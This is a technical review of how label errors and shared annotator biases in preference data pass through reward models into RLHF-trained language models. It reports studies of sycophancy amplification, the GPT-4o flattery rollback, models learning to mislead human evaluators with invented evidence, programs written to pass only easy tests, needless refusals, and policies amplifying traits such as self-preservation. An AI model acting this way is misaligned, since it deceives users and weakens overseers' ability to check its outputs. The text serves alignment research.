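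Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held back from training. The same annotators labeled these pairs under the same guidelines, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels.

Random errors in the test labels make a reward model look worse than it is, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. The formula for random flips also applies here, with the model's true accuracy in place of P. At a flip rate of 20%, models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% score 68% and 65%. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from five points to three.

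Wu's drops in accuracy are also smaller than a developer would see, because he added no flips to the test labels. If the test labels had contained the same 30% of added flips as the training labels, his smaller model would have scored about 55% instead of about 63%. A developer would notice such a low score but couldn't tell whether the labels were bad or the pairs were hard to judge.

Wu found that comparing two models' answers pair by pair is more sensitive than comparing their overall accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, a standard test detected the difference from a model trained on clean labels in 64% of comparisons, and with 20% flipped it always did. But developers don't normally have a clean model to compare against.

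Shared bias has the opposite effect on the score. Take the example of the short correct answer and the long wrong one. On held-out pairs of this type, a reward model that correctly prefers the short answer scores 42% and one that has learned the annotators' bias scores 58%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the biased one.

The pattern-based flips in Xu and colleagues' experiment would be just as hard to notice. With 40% of the training data flipped, a model that had learned both the preferences and the flipping rule perfectly would score 60% on clean labels but 100% on test labels that followed the same rule.

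Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can measure only a reward model's agreement with the annotations, since nobody observes the true scores. They prove that if this agreement is close enough, the model will usually also rank responses in the true order. But the proof assumes that annotators are right at least half the time, however close the two responses are. That assumption fails for any group of pairs on which a shared bias leads most annotators to choose the worse response.

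Testing on someone else's labels helps only if those labels don't share the bias and the test includes pairs that expose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that penalised each of the five features. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' average RewardBench score hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen no reason to prefer the less biased models.

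## How reward errors become model behaviour

If hurried annotators pick the longer answer often enough, a reward model can score a long wrong answer 0.32 points above a short correct one. Although this gap corresponds to only 58% of labels favouring the long answer, training can still make that answer the policy's usual response.

The ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and 1/β measures the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the starting model gives the long wrong answer 20% of the time and the short correct one 80% of the time. If the long answer's reward is 0.32 higher and 1/β is 5, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 5 and raises its share to 56%. If the same share of labels, 28%, had been flipped at random, the short answer's reward would have remained 0.36 higher, and training would have cut the long answer's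 share to 4%.

| Labels | Long answer's reward advantage | Share at strength 1 | Share at strength 5 | Share at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | −0.85 | 10% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 28% random flips | −0.36 | 15% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 28% errors, all favouring length | +0.32 | 26% | 56% | 86% |

Stronger optimisation makes up for random flips but makes the bias worse. However, the table understates the harm from random flips, because it describes a reward model that has learned the exact share of labels on each side, while a real one also gets some rankings wrong.

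### When training strengthens a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let g be 1 for responses with some trait and 0 for all others. For the ideal policy, on any prompt,

share with the trait after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both taken over the starting model's responses. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). A trait therefore increases if it tends to occur with high reward in those responses, even if the reward model doesn't favour the trait itself. For example, if a model's longer answers happen to be more accurate, rewarding accuracy will also make its answers longer.

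For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the trait's starting share, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for responses with and without it. In the example, p is 0.2, M₁ is 5.02, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.80, so the share rises by 0.36.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes little when the starting model almost always behaves the same way. If the model gave the long wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 0.5%. A model that gives a fact very high probability rarely departs from it, so training has little error to reinforce.

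When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately p(1 − p) times the average reward gap between the two groups, divided by β. When optimisation is strong, the highest-scoring responses in each group dominate M₁ and M₀, so the change can have the opposite sign to the average reward gap.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N:

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Best-of-N therefore depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. In the example, best-of-N with the length-biased reward model picks a long answer whenever at least one of the N samples is long, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with 16. Random label flips leave the short answer ranked first, so best-of-N works as well as it would with perfect labels.

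### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

The same paper applies the theorem to sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, let P be the share of people who prefer the agreeing response. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

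with both responses drawn from the starting model. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, B equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. A positive B then means that weak optimisation will make the policy more sycophantic.

If the preferences don't fit exactly, the two can differ, but only by a limited amount:

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

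ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B has to exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. People would produce a B of that size by choosing the agreeing response about 56% of the time on every mixed pair.

If annotators favour answers that match the user's beliefs, they will favour left-wing answers for left-wing users and right-wing answers for right-wing users. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement with both groups, so balancing the dataset politically wouldn't remove this bias.

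Counting how often agreement wins can also mislead. Suppose all corrections have the same score. Nine in ten agreeing responses beat them 60% of the time, and the other one in ten wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. Above a strength of about 0.1, agreement starts to grow even with the negative B, because the policy stops producing the bad responses and produces more of the good ones. If the starting model agreed 20% of the time, the policy at strength 5 would agree 63% of the time. An auditor would therefore need to know the spread of rewards within each group as well as the averages.

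It is less clear why annotators would favour agreement. They might choose the response that seems more supportive, or they might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when annotators write their own prompts, because they are then judging responses to their own beliefs. The researchers didn't test this, but a project could do so by having other people label the same pairs.

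### Sycophancy in public reward models

To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took questions from general-knowledge tests and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". Other prompts challenged the model's first answer by asking if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model was told to support the user in 64 responses and to be accurate in another 64. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

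The three reward models usually gave a higher average score to responses that corrected the user, but on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user had the higher average. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The average gap also predicted how optimisation would affect agreement in another language model's responses. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N on those responses. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the gap favoured it and fell on the others. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so the test supports the theorem without showing where the reward model's preferences came from.

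The 30% to 40% figure may not measure a preference for false answers. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and the supportive ones may also have sounded warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or emotional tone. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so rewarding agreement on prompts like these is not a mistake.

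They also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the theory, but other parts of the training could have caused the change. The experiments show that selecting for a reward that favours agreement produces more agreement, but not that biased annotators created that reward, because the researchers didn't measure any annotator's choices.

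### Rising scores without better responses

Wu tested best-of-N with reward models trained on randomly flipped labels. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected response.

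With no added flips, selection raised that independent score by 0.335 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of this size gives the selected response about a 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen one. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% selection did about as well as picking at random. Yet every corrupted reward model scored its chosen responses higher as N increased.

Those scores would have risen even if the reward model had scored answers at random, because the highest of 64 random numbers is on average higher than the highest of 8. A developer who sees reward rise with N, or during training, learns only that the optimisation is working.

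Wu's standard for the true gain is also limited, because the reference model learned from the original HH-RLHF labels and would score any bias in them as an improvement. A 50% flip rate is far higher than the audits found. Wu acknowledges that best-of-N is a simplified substitute for full reinforcement learning, where the policy can move towards responses the starting model would almost never produce.

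### A biased reward from correct labels

A reward model can learn a bad trait even if every annotator picks the better response. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a policy whose responses cause this. Annotators usually compare responses from the policy being trained, so the policy determines which qualities appear together in the preference data.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, so that when a prompt contained "can you", its good responses tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, then ranked four responses per prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected one did. When people judged responses in the same way, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

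When GPT-4.1 judged pairs of responses that had similar content but only one mentioned AI, it chose the one without the mention 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its choices scored the response that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of such pairs. It had learned to reward mentions of AI because they were correlated with quality in the training data.

Training then amplified the feature. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100% under both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16. Best-of-N also amplified nine more harmful traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and expressions of self-preservation.

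Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred responses that didn't mention AI when the content was similar. Best-of-N still selected more responses that mentioned AI, because those were the policy's better responses. This follows from the covariance theorem, since the trait is correlated with high reward under the starting model whether or not the reward model directly rewards it.

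Two further experiments separate the causes. In the first, best-of-N didn't increase the trait when responses that mentioned AI were no better than the rest, but raised it from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better. In the second, the researchers trained two ordinary models, which didn't link mentioning AI to quality, against reward models that had learned from the skewed data. Mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The skewed data can therefore pass the trait to another model, but the effect was much smaller than when the policy itself linked the trait to quality.

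The experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers controlled how strongly the trait correlated with quality. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training because the researchers created that correlation deliberately. Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises naturally. The mechanism doesn't require intent, despite the word "tampering", and any accidental correlation between quality and an unwanted trait could have the same effect.

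Checks on annotators can't detect this problem. More careful annotators could even make it worse, because they would more consistently choose the better response and the trait that comes with it.

### Training on approval that people can't check

Annotators sometimes reward an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training then makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Paid participants, who could earn bonuses for accuracy, had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program.

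For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from the comparison site now called Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks people made in a pilot study. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but participants approved of more outputs.

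| Task and reward | Change in approval | Participants' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a participant cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests participants ran. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models were correct more often and their mistakes misled people far less often.

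Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models were never given the passages. The policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

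They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, which is strong evidence that the original result isn't typical. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the choice of model or the reasoning mattered as well as the missing text.

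Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human participants or test the other reward model, and they ran only small checks on the programming task. In that task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens (pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the reward models' limited information as part of the design.

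That defence is partly right about annotation, since annotators with a few minutes per pair often can't check a long source. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what can happen when neither the policy nor its judge has enough information. It doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming result is even less like annotation, because a fixed rule supplied the reward.

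### Length, confidence and needless refusal

The evidence on other traits covers different parts of the path from label to policy. For length, controlled rewrites have shown that some public reward models score wordier responses higher, and Wu found that random flips can strengthen the link between length and score. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which training a policy against a reward model learned from StackExchange votes led to longer answers of lower quality. The voters may not have been biased, since longer answers on a site like StackExchange may contain more useful detail. A reward model could learn from accurate votes to associate length with quality, and the policy could then write longer answers that are no better.

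To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers could train two policies on the same pairs, one with labels from careful annotators and the other with labels from hurried ones. If the second policy wrote longer answers that were no better, the likely cause would be that the hurried annotators favoured length as a shortcut.

Overconfidence could develop in a similar way if annotators treat a confident tone as a sign that an answer is correct. The policy would learn to sound equally sure of its correct and incorrect answers, so users could no longer tell from its tone which answers to doubt.

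The persuasion experiments come close to testing this but don't settle it. After the model was trained, participants in the question-answering task said they were completely certain of more wrong answers. However, Wen and colleagues recorded the participants' confidence, not how confident the model sounded. They also warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from saying they were unsure. Some reward models even err in the opposite direction, as they often disagreed with people about vague answers in the rewriting experiments.

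The cause of needless refusals is clearer. Changing the preference data and retraining reduced them in OpenAI's experiment and, for most identity groups, in the small models trained on HH-RLHF. The data therefore caused some of the refusals, although OpenAI's labels could all have been correct.

OpenAI's result also shows a limit of the exponential formula, which treats each prompt separately. The reward model scored refusals of safe prompts slightly below helpful answers, so a policy that followed the formula would have refused them less often than the starting model did. But a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose refusing earns 3 points more than answering on unsafe prompts and 0.1 points less on safe ones, and the policy hasn't learned to tell the two apart. If half the prompts are unsafe, refusing everything earns 1.45 points more on average than answering everything.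 Something like this could explain why a small weakness in the reward for safe prompts led to refusal everywhere.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

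OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account describes several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

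Changing the weights of the signals in a reward can reverse which response scores higher, even when the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.5 points below a candid one, while user feedback scores it 1 point above. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering response scores 0.35 points lower overall. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering response scores 0.1 points higher, and stronger optimisation then produces more flattery.

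OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on the new reward signal, because both depended on what users liked in the moment.

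The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show what the cause was, because OpenAI reversed all the changes together. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up signal, which would test the explanation directly.

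The GPT-4o case also provides little evidence of how often paid annotators favour agreement. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is usually judging a single reply to their own message, without guidelines, and may be the person the reply flatters. Annotators usually compare two replies, often to someone else's message, under written guidelines.

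## Repairing the data or the training

A developer who suspects bad labels can clean the dataset, change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm, or let an AI judge take over some of the annotators' work. All of these methods can reduce random error, but most leave in place a bias that annotators share, and some make it stronger.

### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Developers usually start cleaning preference data by checking the labels with a model. If the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, the developer removes the pair or flips its label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. In the AI-judge version, GPT-4o scored both responses. In the reward-gap version, the researchers trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the 10% to 40% of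 pairs with the lowest average reward gaps. In the voting version, six public reward models compared the responses, and a pair counted as suspect if all six, or in another variant more than half, ranked the rejected response higher. Other methods ignored the labels and kept, for example, only the most complex prompts.

For each cleaned dataset, they trained Llama3-8B with DPO and had a separate reward model score its responses. The table gives the average scores for the main methods.

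| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six voters, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six voters, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
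| Most voters, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most voters, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only one of the 13 methods, removing the pairs that most voters disputed, gave better results than the uncleaned data on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With four other base models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on the other two datasets.

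Five methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping helps only if the label is wrong and the other response is better. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that most voters disputed, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A reward model can learn little from such pairs, whichever response is labeled better. Flipping also introduces an error whenever the flagged label was correct. In the audit by Song and colleagues, Gemini rejected only 31.5% of the flagged labels, so flipping them all would have more than doubled the errors among those pairs, as judged by Gemini.

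Some of the benchmark's results may be due to chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six voters dispute cut the score to 3.27, but removing the pairs that most of them dispute, which include all of the first set, raised it to 8.48. Label quality can't easily explain that difference, and the results have no error bars. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that without correct labels they can't tell how many errors each method missed or how many good labels it discarded.

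*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had more success with flipping. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the ones it contradicted, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. With the flipped HH-RLHF labels, DPO produced a model that beat its starting point in 55.7% of comparisons, up from 51.0% with the original labels. For the summaries, the rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could be chance even with 4,000 test prompts. Reward-gap flipping lowered the HH-RLHF score in Yeh and Li's benchmark, but the two studies used different base models, reward models and judges, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

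Developers can also drop pairs whose two responses receive similar rewards, regardless of which response is labelled better. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted HH-RLHF pairs by the size of the reward gap, ignoring its sign. Keeping the 60% with the largest gaps raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 80.1% to 89.8%, while the best random subset reached 80.5%. These figures come from the best of several cut-offs, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Results got worse when the researchers kept less than about half of the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. The filter also keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, because those gaps are large too.

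### How cleaning can import a model's bias

In the earlier example of a short correct answer and a long wrong one, hurried annotators reversed 28% of the labels, always in favour of the long answer, so only 42% favoured the short one. A reward model that has learned this pattern scores the long answer higher on every such pair. If a developer removes the pairs whose labels don't match the model's ranking, this removes all the labels that favour the short answer and leaves only those that favour the long one.

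A model trained on other data can cause the same damage to good labels. Suppose careful annotators prefer the short answer 70% of the time, and the cleaning model scores it higher on a share m of such pairs, independently of the annotators' choices. After the developer removes every disagreement, the best-fitting gap is

gap after removal = gap before removal + ln(m / (1 − m))

If the model overrates length so much that m is 20%, the gap goes from 0.85 in favour of the short answer to 0.54 in favour of the long one. Flipping the disputed labels replaces the annotators' preference with the model's, and the gap becomes 1.39 in favour of the long answer.

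A test can easily miss this. If the reward model that scores the final policy also overrates length, the cleaned data will seem to have produced a better policy. Yeh and Li kept their scoring model separate from the six voters, but separate models can still have similar biases. They also checked GPT-4o's comparisons against human judgements on 50 HH-RLHF examples and found good agreement. This is reassuring about that dataset, but 50 examples are too few to rule out a shared bias.

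### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, a developer can assume that a share ε of them are and adjust the loss. Label smoothing mixes in a little of the opposite label:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label) + ε × loss(reversed label)

Label smoothing stops training from pushing the reward gap towards infinity because of a single label. With the smoothing parameter ε at 0.2, the loss for one label is lowest at a gap of 1.39. Smoothing limits overfitting, but random label flips already shrink the average gap, and smoothing shrinks it further.

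Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

If each label flips with probability ε, a corrected loss can make the contributions of the wrong labels cancel on average, so that the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels. However, the correction makes training noisier. The bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so keeping the bound constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

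The method also needs an accurate flip rate. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A and 10% of labels flip, so 82% of the labels favor A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 25% would infer that an impossible 114% of people prefer A, and the loss would keep falling however large the reward gap grew. The researchers treat the flip rate, ε, as known in their proofs and tune it on held-out data in practice. For HH-RLHF, the auditors' estimates differ too much to give a reliable value.

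Even the right rate doesn't help if the errors all go in the same direction. The table shows the result of applying each loss to the 28% example, where the true gap is 0.85. Positive numbers favour the short answer.

| Loss, with ε at 0.28 | Gap if errors are random | Gap if all errors favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.36 | −0.32 |
| Smoothed | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Corrected | +0.85 | −0.76 |

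If errors are random, the correction recovers the true gap exactly. It more than doubles a gap that is already in the wrong direction when the errors all favour length. The correction multiplies the distance between the observed preference and 50% by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 for any flip rate ε between 0 and 50%, so the preference moves further from 50% on whichever side it started. With the earlier starting share of 20% and an optimisation strength of 5, the policy would give the long wrong answer 92% of the time, compared with 56% under the ordinary loss.

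Xu and colleagues, whose experiments flipped labels according to a rule, let the flip rate vary between pairs. Their flipping-aware loss is

loss = −log[(1 − ε_x) p + ε_x (1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and ε_x is the estimated flip rate for pair x. The formula is the same as Crowd-BT's, with a reliability for each pair instead of each annotator. A small logistic model estimates ε_x from features of the pair, such as the responses' length. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If the estimate rises above 50%, the loss can treat the label as reversed.

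With 40% of HH Golden's labels flipped, the method was still 98.8% accurate, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO and 56.8% for the uniform correction. But at a flip rate of 20%, the uniform correction beat ordinary DPO by four points. This test was easier than real annotation because the flips followed a fairly simple pattern that the method could learn. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but didn't improve the win rate of the trained model's responses.

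The flipping-aware loss can't represent a preference for longer answers either. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in their lengths, and both are the same whichever response won. The model can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that the mistakes favour the longer response. Given the true flip rate of 28% for the pairs in the example, the loss would produce the same wrong gap as the uniform correction.

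Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a way of matching two collections of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data, roughly one minus the expected noise rate, and the labels with the largest mismatch are left out of training.

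After the researchers flipped labels in three datasets, SelectiveRM's squared prediction error was 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057, compared with 0.083, 0.120 and 0.089 for ordinary training. The best competing methods came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. These labels rated single responses as good or bad, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.745 on a safety benchmark after training with SelectiveRM's rewards and 0.727 after training with ordinary ones.

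Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes clean labels are more consistent with similar texts than noisy ones are, and that it may fail if noise resembles a systematic pattern. When annotators share a preference for longer texts, their errors form such a pattern, and the careful labels look like the outliers.

Results on real labels are less encouraging than those on simulated flips. When Yeh and Li trained with the corrected loss on uncleaned data, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning the data by majority vote improved its scores, but not enough to match ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. The flip rate they used may have fit the data poorly, but a developer working with real labels would have the same difficulty choosing one.

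### AI judges under pressure

If annotators are tired or inconsistent, a developer might replace them with AI judges, which don't get tired and cost far less. Wu tested whether 15 models from eight providers would keep their choices on 200 HH-RLHF pairs. Each model chose a response and explained why. In one condition, the next message calmly congratulated the model as if it had preferred the other response, and asked for details. In another, the message correctly identified the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.

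Nine models accepted the calm false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. This was an easier test than the one Wu gave people, because each model's original answer was still in the conversation. When the models had given their choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected the false statement almost every time in both versions.

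Pressure had a much larger effect. Wu tested 15 models, but a coding error mixed the two conditions for two of them. Among the other 13, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. The person applying the pressure gave no reasons and always pushed for whichever response the model had rejected, so the new choices contain almost no information about the quality of the responses.

This matters less when a judge labels each pair in a single step, as AI judges often do, than when a reviewer questions the judge's labels or several judges discuss a pair before deciding. The tested models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rates may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026.

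### When several judges make the same mistake

Developers often use several judges and keep only the pairs on which they agree. The value of that agreement depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. For n judges, the effective number of independent ones is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. At that correlation, the ten judges carry as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about five. This estimate doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

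More capable judges made fewer errors but were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different providers barely helped, because leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

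Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, but their errors would appear correlated at about 0.46, because the judges who correctly answer a wrongly keyed pair are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges. But those judges make so many errors of their own that a faulty key affects their correlation much less.

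Studies of other tasks also find heavy overlap between judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items in a classification task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Mixing model families did help there, as the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

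Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree would remove many individual mistakes but leave the ones annotators share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule. When they applied this approach to eight factuality datasets, the result was a plain majority vote every time.

People can also check a selection of the AI's labels. In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o labels the data, a reward model trained on those labels picks out the doubtful ones, and people review them. With checks on 6% of HH-RLHF, the resulting model beat its starting point 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the same number of random checks and 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels alone. But the "human" checks came from the flipped labels described above, which a reward model had already revised, so real annotators might improve the data less. People also mainly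 review labels that don't fit the overall pattern. If GPT-4o consistently overrates long answers, the reward model will too, and few of those labels will reach a person.

### Which repair fits which failure

The same repair can help with one failure and aggravate another.

| Failure | Repair that fits | Repair that can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Spam from random clicking | Identify the annotators through repeated pairs and working times, then drop their labels | Dropping whoever disagrees most with others |
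| Fatigue that leads to guessing | Shorter sessions, more labels, or a corrected loss with a measured flip rate | Flipping every label a model disputes |
| Fatigue that leads to shortcuts | Relabelling late-shift pairs and adding pairs that expose the shortcut | A corrected loss with one flip rate |
| Ambiguous guidelines | Clarifying the question and relabelling the affected pairs | Majority votes under the same guidelines |
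| Stable disagreement | Keeping every label and predicting the spread, or choosing a rule openly | Keeping only unanimous pairs |

Majority voting hides ambiguity. In the padlock example, 66% of labels favoured giving the instructions, mainly because the annotator who put helpfulness first worked faster. If three annotators drawn in the same proportions voted on each pair, the majority would favour giving them 73% of the time. The reward gap would rise from 0.66 to 1.0, even though the developers still hadn't decided whether helpfulness or safety comes first.

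Consensus filters similarly exaggerate majority tastes. If 60% of people prefer brief answers and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators agree, 77% of the remaining pairs favour brevity. The reward gap triples from 0.41 to 1.22, even though people's preferences haven't changed. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization carries a related risk because it treats annotators who match the consensus as more reliable. Distributional reward models can retain the split in preferences.

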